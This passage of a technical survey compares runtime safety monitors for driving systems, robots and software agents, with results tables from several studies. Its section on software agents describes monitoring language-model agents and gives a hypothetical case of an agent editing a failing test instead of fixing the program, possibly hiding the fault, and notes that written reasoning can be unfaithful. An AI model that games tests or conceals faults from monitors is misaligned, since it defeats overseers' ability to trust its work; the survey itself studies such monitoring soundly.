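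*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the two on the same 265 failures in a driving simulator. It also tested ensembles, in which several copies of the steering network, trained from different random starting points, process each image. The more the copies' steering angles differ, the higher the uncertainty. Some failures happened in weather or light that the network had not been trained on, and others happened in familiar sunshine because the researchers had deliberately damaged the network. The table averages results for warnings 1, 2 and 3 seconds before a failure.

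| Conditions | Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme weather or darkness | SelfOracle | 95% | 72% |
| Extreme weather or darkness | ThirdEye | 94% | 19% |
| Extreme weather or darkness | Ensemble of five | 100% | 42% |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | SelfOracle | 84% | 44% |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | ThirdEye | 75% | 12% |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | Ensemble of five | 89% | 91% |
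| Sunshine, faulty network | SelfOracle | 57% | 65% |
| Sunshine, faulty network | ThirdEye | 95% | 43% |
| Sunshine, faulty network | Ensemble of five | 92% | 100% |

SelfOracle predicted failures well when the images were unusual, but poorly when the images were ordinary and the network was at fault. It predicted 82 percent of the faulty networks' failures 1 s ahead but only 41 percent 3 s ahead, probably because the camera view became unusual only once the car was drifting off the road. ThirdEye predicted 91 percent of those failures 3 s ahead but raised many false alarms.

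The ensemble gave the best balance, and running five copies took only 2.5 ms per image. It is hard to classify as black-box or white-box. Grewal and colleagues call it a white-box method, but it compares only the copies' outputs, and Ferreira and colleagues class ensembles as output monitors. The figures probably overstate how well all three methods work, because the researchers report each one at the alarm threshold that worked best for it in the test. In addition, the simulated car only had to stay on an otherwise empty track.

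### Reading the messages between modules

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested SelfOracle in traffic, running Baidu's Apollo, a complete open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their own monitor reads the messages between Apollo's modules, which contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. It uses the last ten frames of these messages to estimate the risk of a collision within 3 s.

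The table compares it with SelfOracle and with time to collision, a simple calculation from the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles. The researchers set all three to raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of safe frames. The warning times are averages for the collisions that each monitor predicted with at least three alarms in a row.

| Traffic situation | Monitor | Dangerous frames detected | Average warning |
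| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars cutting in on a highway | Time to collision | 23.1% | 1.22 s |
| Cars cutting in on a highway | SelfOracle | 30.6% | 1.10 s |
| Cars cutting in on a highway | Module messages | 47.0% | 2.31 s |
| Junction without traffic lights | Time to collision | 21.6% | 1.31 s |
| Junction without traffic lights | SelfOracle | 52.5% | 1.67 s |
| Junction without traffic lights | Module messages | 76.3% | 2.48 s |

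At 100 km/h, a car travels about 34 m during the extra 1.2 s of warning on the highway. But only one in five of the new monitor's highway alarms was correct, because dangerous frames were rare. A 5 percent false-alarm rate means 3 s of false alarms in every minute of safe driving, which is too much for a monitor that brakes hard each time.

The new monitor had an advantage in training as well as in access. Cheng and colleagues trained it on recordings that included collisions in the same two situations, whereas SelfOracle learns only from normal driving. They also tried versions that read only some of the messages. At the junction, a version that read only the list of detected obstacles did almost as well as the full monitor and better than one that read only the planned path and commands. Much of the useful information was therefore about the traffic, and a black-box monitor with good sensors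 and its own perception software might obtain similar information.

Retraining the monitor on the kinds of scenarios it had misjudged raised its detection rate on the highway from 47.0 to 53.9 percent. At the junction, where it already performed well, the rate rose by about one percentage point.

### Do activations add anything to the output?

Many newer driving systems use a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. Inside it, lists of numbers represent each nearby road user, the car itself and each piece of the road. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a monitor that multiplies each list by learned weights to get a danger score *ℓ* and then combines the *N* scores:

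*r* = ln((1/*N*) Σₙ e^*ℓ*ₙ)

The formula keeps one dangerous object from being masked by many safe ones. If nine objects score −3 and one scores +3, the ordinary average is −2.4, which would indicate little danger, but *r* is 0.72.

The researchers trained the monitor to predict collisions, traffic violations and departures from the route within the next 2 s. They tested it on three driving networks in CARLA and compared it with several monitors that do not use activations. The strongest of these other monitors overall measured how abruptly the planned path and controls changed. The table gives results with false alarms in at most 5 percent of frames. A missed failure counts as 0 s of warning.

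| Driving network | What the monitor reads | AUROC | Failures predicted | Average warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveTransformer | Changes in the plan | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Activations | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Changes in the plan | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Activations | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Changes in the plan | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
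| VAD | Activations | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

The activation monitor had the higher AUROC every time, but it clearly predicted more failures only on UniAD. The test set had only 44 routes, so a single failure accounts for more than two percentage points.

For this table, Liang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the test routes, which is impossible for a car already on the road. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the output monitor predicted 60.1 percent of DriveTransformer's failures, compared with 43.7 percent for the activation monitor. The activation monitor still did better on the other two networks.

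Training also explains part of the activation monitor's lead. When a simple model was trained on the same changes in the plan, its average warning time on DriveTransformer and VAD was within 0.03 s of the activation monitor's.

Advani and colleagues tested whether activations help a monitor that already has the network's output. They trained one monitor on activations, one on information available without them, and one on both. For the lane-mapping network, the second monitor used the map the network drew. For VAD, it used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of failure.

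| Failure | Activations only | Without activations | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped lanes are off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD's path is more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD's path touches the road boundary when the human driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD's path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

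Adding activations brought no measurable improvement. The second row could be misleading, because the planned path is part of the definition of the failure. The last two rows don't have this problem, because they depend on road boundaries and road users, which the monitor without activations had no data about.

Comparing the activation monitor only with weaker baselines would have suggested the opposite conclusion. With failure defined as either a large deviation from the human driver's path or a collision, the activation monitor scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for a monitor given only the car's motion and the driving command, and 0.815 for one given only the planned path and the command. A monitor given the motion, path and command together scored 0.900.

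Both studies found that activations contain warnings of failure. They reached different conclusions about whether these warnings add information that a well-trained output monitor lacks, and their tests differ too much to settle the question. Liang and colleagues let each network drive and recorded its crashes, while Advani and colleagues compared plans with recordings of human drivers, so a bad plan never had consequences. Both used simple monitors, and a more complex one might extract more information.

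The output monitors in both studies are white-box too, because a planned path is internal data. These results give a designer who can already intercept the plan a reason to train a good monitor on it before trying to monitor the network's internals.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", directly into robot movements. Because it may not produce a readable plan for a guardrail to check, several research groups have built detectors that predict whether the robot is about to fail.

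SAFE (2025) trains a small network on the model's activations to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues compared SAFE with other detectors on 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, at six tasks. They first trained the detectors on all six tasks, then repeatedly trained them on three and tested them on the other three. The table gives the AUROC for whole attempts.

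| What the detector reads | Detector | Examples of failure needed? | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty of the images | FAIL-Detect, image version | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Novelty of the images | FIPER, image part | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Uncertainty in the planned actions | FIPER, action part | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Consistency of the planned actions | STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.482 |
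| Novelty of the activations | FAIL-Detect, activation version | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Activations, trained on successes and failures | SAFE | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |

On new tasks, novelty became a poor sign of failure, whether the detector used images or activations, because everything about a new task is unfamiliar. SAFE lost little accuracy because it had learned to recognize failure itself. Access to the activations was not enough for this; SAFE also needed 300 recorded failures, which are easy to collect in a simulator but harder to collect on a real robot, which can break things.

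Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a detector that learns only from successes. It estimates from the activations what share of the task remains, *ζ̂*, and compares this with the share that should remain at time *t* if a successful attempt takes *μ* seconds on average:

*s* = *ζ̂* − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

Suppose the task normally takes 20 s, so 25 percent of it should remain after 15 s. If the activations indicate that 60 percent remains, *s* is 0.35 and the robot is probably stuck. In tests on six tasks with a real robot, the detector's AUROC was 0.78. The detector looks for lack of progress, so it could miss a robot that knocks over a glass while progressing on schedule.

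In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, activations did add information beyond the output. Their detector combines the type of change in the input with statistics on the robot's movements, such as how often the gripper opens and closes. After 60 actions, its AUROC was 0.791 without the activations from those steps and 0.850 with them. The activations contain information about the scene during the attempt that the movement statistics lack, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the one for driving networks. A separate camera might have supplied some of that information.

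*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines the two sources. It checks whether activations in the last layer are unlikely given the training data and whether successive action plans agree where they overlap in time. The first check can detect an unfamiliar situation while the robot is still moving smoothly.

All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. A robot can fail by dropping a sponge without harming anyone, or succeed in delivering a knife to the table after swinging it past a child's face. A safety monitor would need training examples labelled for danger, or separate rules about distance and speed.

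### Software agents

Models first used for software tasks increasingly control robots. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, for example to run a program, edit a file or send an email. Dong and colleagues estimate that the share of robotics papers in which such an agent operates the robot rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 4.5 percent in October.

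A monitor can observe a software agent's tool calls, its written reasoning and the activations inside the model. Tool calls are the agent's requests to run commands, which the monitor can intercept. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Usually only the company running the model can access its activations.

Tool calls show what the agent is about to do but often not why. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent edits the test instead. The test may have been wrong, or the agent may be hiding the fault. The edit looks the same either way, but the agent's written reasoning may include a sentence such as "changing the expected value is the quickest way to pass".

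In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a language-model agent's reasoning helps another language model monitor it. In some tests, the researchers changed the task in a way that altered the agent's behaviour, and the monitor had to detect that influence. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, though no model's reasoning revealed everything.

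A model's written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong because it is itself an output, which the model computes from its activations just as it computes a tool call. The reasoning becomes part of the input for later steps, so it can influence the action, but the action need not follow from it. The model can also perform steps in its layers without writing them down, or write a plausible explanation for a choice that depended on something else.

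Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its action can expose some mismatches. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) does this for a driving model by checking whether the model's path fits its written description of the manoeuvre. If the model writes "slow down for the cyclist" but its path has the car speeding up, the description is wrong. The description may still be wrong even if the car slows down, because the model may have responded to a red light and never detected the cyclist.

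Activations are closer to the computation, but someone has to work out what they represent. Engineers can train a detector on them, as SAFE does for robots, if they have enough labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. To find out whether the detector is worth having, they would need to test whether it improves on a monitor that already reads the tool calls and the reasoning, in a comparison like the one Advani and colleagues ran on driving networks.

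## Architectures that combine independent sensing with internal access

A software agent's tool calls, reasoning and activations all come from the system that the monitor is supposed to check. The same is true of a robot's scans and position estimates when the monitor uses them in place of its own measurements. A command request also comes from the controller, but the monitor can rely on it more safely. If the motors accept commands only from the monitor, they will receive exactly the request that it approves, whatever led the controller to make it. The monitor therefore has to judge only whether a request for 1.5 m/s is safe, while a reported distance of 3 m to the nearest pedestrian may itself be wrong.

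The delivery robot's monitor can therefore take command requests from inside the controller and measure its surroundings with its own scanner and speed sensor. It can still delay braking until the robot is 0.55 m from a pedestrian, as long as the motors respond as commanded, and mud on the controller's scanner no longer affects its measurements. This design requires a second scanner, and the monitor can use only simple methods to detect obstacles. That may be enough at walking pace on a pavement. Cars need better perception, and engineers have tried several ways of providing it without relying on the controller's model of its surroundings.

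### Certified control

*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, says a car's monitor should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), sound (able to prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions) and honest (intervening only when there is a danger). It argues that a conventional monitor can have at most two of these properties. In snow, for example, lidar beams bounce off the flakes. A monitor that ignores nearby points until they fill a tenth of the view can miss a motorcycle, while one with a much lower threshold brakes for snowflakes. A monitor that filters out the snow is probably too complex to verify.

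A design from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute lets the controller choose which sensor readings to send to the monitor. With each proposed action, the controller must send a certificate that contains the action, sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent or alter any. The monitor then checks the evidence. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

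For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled from the car to that spot without hitting anything. The monitor checks that:

- the points span the width and height of the lane;
- they all lie beyond the car's stopping distance;
- they include points from every row of laser beams that falls within the lane;
- no horizontal gap between them is too wide.

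In one setting, the widest permitted gap is 3.5 cm at a distance of 3.7 m and 90 cm at 96 m, about half a degree in both cases.

Suppose the delivery robot uses this check and a pedestrian's leg, 10 cm wide, is 0.5 m ahead. The robot needs 0.55 m to stop, so points on the leg are too close to count as evidence. If the controller mistakes them for snow and leaves them out, the certificate has a gap 10 cm wide, but the setting allows only about 5 mm. The controller cannot fill the gap, because no beam passed through the leg. Without a valid certificate, the monitor blocks the command or substitutes a safer one. It can do the same if the controller freezes and stops sending certificates.

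Chow and colleagues tested the check on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then made the controller also filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the gaps this left. The monitor needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part of the work, and checked a certificate in tens of milliseconds.

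A second kind of certificate covers lane markings. The monitor checks that the two proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from real cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong detections. It also failed when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 s on average, which is too slow for a production car.

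Camera images are weaker evidence than lidar points, because a strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. The researchers therefore added lidar points to show that each line lay on the ground. The monitor then rejected a line of tape raised on a platform. But the controller also calculates where the ground is, without supplying proof, so the monitor could still miss an error in that calculation.

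A signature proves which sensor produced a reading, but not that the reading is correct or recent. A faulty controller could justify its action with points measured just before a pedestrian stepped out, unless each reading carries a signed time that the monitor compares with its own clock. The tests covered the checks but not the signatures. The monitor can also miss small obstacles. At 96 m, the setting above can rule out the presence of a car but not a motorcycle, and a thin horizontal barrier can fit between two rows of beams. The monitor also stops for a paper bag, because it cannot distinguish one from a rock of the same size.

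### Two layers that compare obstacles

The monitor can also run its own simple perception software and compare the results with the controller's. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer that does this for Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The layer groups lidar points into obstacles using geometry, without a neural network, and reads Apollo's list of detected objects. If an obstacle is missing from that list, the layer calculates whether the car could hit it before stopping. If so, it brakes; otherwise, it only reports the omission to Apollo.

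The safety layer can also help the controller. It detects obstacles in 7 ms on average, whereas one step of Apollo's perception takes 69 ms, so Apollo could use these detections to choose which parts of the scene to process first. The safety guarantee does not depend on Apollo doing so.

The geometric method is simple enough for engineers to calculate what it is certain to detect. With the lidar in the tests, it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*, both in metres, if

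*y* ≥ 0.037*x* − 0.034

This assumes that the obstacle is wide enough to hit, not too close to the car, and not hidden by fog or rain. For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, the guaranteed range is 21.2 m. After subtracting a margin of 0.1 m to get the available distance *D*, Bansal and colleagues calculate the highest speed from which the car can stop:

*v* = −*aL* + √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*)

Here *a* is the braking deceleration, 7.5 m/s², and *L* is the computing delay, 0.01 s. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. It depends heavily on the obstacle. For a person lying on the road (0.25 m high), the same formulas give a range of 7.7 m and a speed of 38 km/h.

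The assumed delay is too short, because the researchers measured up to 38 ms for one of the safety layer's two steps and up to 10 ms for the other. Allowing for the combined 48 ms lowers the saloon car's limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

Simulator tests of the design placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They covered every combination of eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten distances from 10 to 100 m, with ten runs of each. The tests imitated a perception failure by making the safety layer treat the obstacle as missing from Apollo's list. At speeds up to 17.71 m/s, the car did as well as one that braked from the start of the run. Even immediate braking could not prevent every crash, because a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and some runs began 10 m from the obstacle. Above 17.71 m/s, the car sometimes stopped in time, partly because false detections had already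 made it brake.

The comparison covers only whether Apollo has detected an obstacle, not how Apollo responds to it. If a deer jumps onto the road and Apollo fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. The safety layer cannot judge whether swerving would cause a worse crash, so it releases the brakes once Apollo detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had detected the pedestrian but mispredicted her path, so comparing detected obstacles would probably not have revealed an error to correct.

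Fog can also invalidate the guarantee by weakening the lidar's laser beams. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a car should slow to about a third of its clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. To apply these lower limits, the safety layer needs a measurement of how well the lidar is working.

### Adjusting the margin to sensor quality

*Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes the safety kernel from KARYON, a research project on cooperating vehicles. The kernel receives reports of sensor quality, in the form of a validity score for each source of data, and regular signals that the components are still running. It does not need the controller's plan.

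Designers define several levels of service for each function. At level 1, a car keeps a long distance from whatever is in front, and the designers have shown that this distance is safe even with poor data. Level 2 allows a shorter distance but requires a higher validity score, above 70 in one example. If the score drops to 70 or below, or the data repeatedly arrive late, the kernel returns the car to level 1.

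For the delivery robot, the rule could change the allowance for measurement error. Suppose the scanner is accurate to 5 cm when its score is above 70 and to 30 cm otherwise. The interceptor would then brake 0.60 m from a pedestrian in good conditions and 0.85 m away in poor ones.

The kernel must check its rules fast enough to change the margin in time. With 100 rules, a check took about 6 ms on a processor built from programmable logic and 0.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Casimiro and colleagues also designed a hardware observer that raises an alarm if the kernel takes too long or receives more messages than its designers allowed for.

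The scores can be wrong because they come from components that may be faulty. If a scanner is wrong by half a metre but reports a score of 90, the short margin stays in place, and the kernel has no second measurement that could reveal the error. A program that resends an old scan on schedule also passes the timing check. A high score therefore justifies a shorter margin only if engineers have confirmed by testing that the score drops whenever the sensor degrades. A low score is still a good reason to slow down.

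### Handing control to a remote operator

A monitor that stops a vehicle also needs a way to get it moving again. With the dependability cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, a person decides whether to restart the vehicle. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for driverless parcel vans.

The cage reads the van's speed, steering angle, lidar and camera. It uses the speed and steering angle to calculate a zone in the van's path that must stay clear. It can therefore estimate where the van is heading without access to the plan, but it cannot detect a turn until the wheels start to steer. If too many lidar points fall inside the zone, the cage triggers an emergency stop and alerts a remote operator, who watches live images from the van. It does the same if the camera image becomes blurred,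 for instance by leaves on the lens.

If children are playing on the road, the operator can wait for them to leave. If a rubbish bin has narrowed the road, the operator can override the cage's normal margin by switching the van to a limited mode that requires less distance from obstacles. The operator must keep watching and confirm that the problem is over before the van returns to full autonomy.

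Aniculaesei and colleagues generated the mode-switching software from a model that a model checker can verify. The proof assumes that delays between the sensors, the van and the operator are negligible. If the video is half a second old, a van travelling at 5 m/s is 2.5 m ahead of where the operator's screen shows it.

The system was tested on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. When a translucent bag was put over the camera, the cage requested a stop. It also requested a stop when the full-size vehicle was driven towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s, but only 1 m before impact. That would be too late, because even at 5 m/s a vehicle that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 1.7 m to stop. The paper does not report where the vehicle came to rest, so the trial is evidence of detection and handover but not of collision avoidance.

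The cage also uses the van's sensors, so if the lidar misses an obstacle, detecting it may depend on the operator alone, who watches video from the van's own camera.

### Safe-ROS as designed and as built

A monitor's first prototype can be less independent than its designers intend. Benjumea and colleagues clearly distinguish the intended independence of Safe-ROS, their monitor for a nuclear-inspection robot, from the independence its first prototype provides.

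| Part | Intended design | Prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | Separate | Shared |
| Lidar | A separate one for the monitor | Shared |
| ROS programs | None in common | Some shared, including the one that flattens the lidar scan |
| Decision software | Different | Different: rules in a Java framework for the monitor, C++ and Python for the controller |

Running different software from the planner protects the monitor from a mistake in the planner's code, but not from a lidar failure, a computer crash or an obstacle dropped by the flattening program.

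When the monitor sends a stop signal, a small program on the command path replaces the planner's commands with a speed of zero. A proof in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, shows that a model of this program outputs zero after a stop signal and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

Safe-ROS lets the planner's commands through unless the monitor sends a stop signal. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection to ROS while the robot is moving, those commands pass unchecked. In certified control, by contrast, the car needs a valid certificate to continue. Safe-ROS could get similar protection if the robot needed new permission from the monitor several times a second to keep moving.

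The proof of the monitor's rules establishes only that whenever the monitor's list of beliefs includes "too close", the list will eventually include "stopped". It sets no limit on how long this takes. The monitor also adds "stopped" to the list after sending the signal, without measuring the wheels, so a robot with a runaway motor would still satisfy the rule.

Benjumea and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a university laboratory. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time. In the simulation, the planner came too close to obstacles so often that the team had to change its settings, and the monitor still had to intervene several times afterwards. The researchers point out that stopping may not be enough, since the robot could stop beside a hazard.

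### Two isolated systems on one chip

A second computer adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matters on a small robot. A hypervisor offers some of the same protection on a single chip. This software divides the chip into virtual machines, each running its own operating system. If one virtual machine crashes or an attacker takes it over, the others should keep running.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tried this at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, on the same model of robot as Safe-ROS. Their hypervisor, CLARE, gave each virtual machine its own processor cores, memory and device connections. One machine ran a neural network that steered the robot and had access to the internet. The other ran the monitor, had no internet access and controlled the lidar and the motors.

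The monitor's side receives each lidar scan first, reduces it to three distances (straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side), and passes them to the network. The network returns a requested speed and turning rate. The monitor lets the request through, caps the speed at 1.5 or 1 m/s as obstacles get closer, or stops the robot until a person allows it to continue. The two sides exchange messages through two areas of memory, and each side can write to only one. The network therefore cannot alter the monitor's measurements, and its commands cannot reach the motors without passing through the monitor, as complete interception requires.

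In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving robot, and the monitor sent a stop command within one lidar cycle of 100 ms. In another, they doubled the network's output to simulate an attack. The monitor capped the speed near walls, and the robot finished its course without a collision. The simulated attack used a speed setting that the researchers had built in for the purpose, so it did not test whether a real attacker could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors hold shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

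The two sides still share the lidar, the program that reduces its scans, the chip and the hypervisor, so a lidar fault could mislead both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. A power failure would stop both sides at once, so the brakes would have to engage without power.

Isolation added little delay. More than 99 percent of test messages made the round trip between the two sides within 10 microseconds. Timing was tighter in a second experiment, where a network balancing a pendulum upright had to issue a command every 4 ms. The longest measured cycle, including the network's computation, took 3.98 ms.

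The monitor's side also contained more than the safety rules. For the pendulum, it ran on one core with a small real-time operating system. For the robot, it needed two of the chip's four cores, Linux and ROS 2, mainly to use existing lidar and motor software. Verifying all of that would be much harder than verifying the speed-capping rules.

### Deciding which source prevails

Every connection between the controller and the monitor needs an agreed format, units and time limit, and engineers have to verify that both sides handle them correctly. The monitor also has to cope with messages its designers never expected, because a malformed certificate that crashes the program checking it would disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues assume that messages between the two layers arrive on time and without loss, and Aniculaesei and colleagues assume negligible delays, but the KARYON kernel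 checks for late data.

A second source of information also creates disagreements. Suppose the delivery robot's controller and monitor detect pedestrians independently. Each misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and each reports a pedestrian who is not there on 1 delivery in 50. The designer can have the robot stop when either reports a pedestrian, or only when both do.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Deliveries with an unnecessary stop |
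| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop if either reports a pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 25 |
| Stop only if both do | About 1 in 50 | At most 1 in 2,500 |

Stopping when either source reports danger is much safer than relying on one source, but it nearly doubles the unnecessary stops. Stopping only when both report danger makes the robot miss twice as many dangers as it would with one source. Shared faults would make the 1 in 10,000 figure worse, as in the earlier common-cause calculation.

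When two reports disagree, a machine that can safely stop should normally act on the more cautious one. The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator did this when its two speed measurements disagreed. But false stops give designers a reason to weaken this rule. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones around their robot small because larger ones would have stopped it too often in a corridor 2 m wide.

A milder first response reduces that pressure. If only one source reports a pedestrian, the delivery robot could slow to 0.5 m/s while both sources take new measurements. At that speed, an interceptor can stop the robot within 0.21 m, and a false report delays it by a few seconds. Slowing suddenly is less of an option for a car on a motorway.

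The designer can also give each source priority on the questions where it is more reliable. A lidar check is good evidence that something is in the way, and a camera with a neural network is better at telling whether it is a paper bag. But if the monitor lets the vehicle drive over anything the network classifies as a bag, the vehicle will also drive over a rock or child misclassified as one. A safer rule is that unverified information from the controller may make the monitor intervene earlier but never later. Bansal and colleagues depart from this rule when their safety layer releases the brakes because Apollo has detected the deer. They accept the risk because their safety layer cannot plan a way around an obstacle.

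The cautious rule can leave a robot stranded. If a wet leaf sticks to the monitor's scanner, the monitor may report an obstacle 10 cm away until someone removes the leaf, even if the controller's camera shows a clear path. A remote operator could look at the camera image and let the robot continue, but would be relying on the same camera as the controller. Backing the robot up by 20 cm can provide better evidence. If the reported distance stays at 10 cm, the "obstacle" is moving with the robot and is probably on the scanner. The monitor could allow this test only if it has a working rear sensor.
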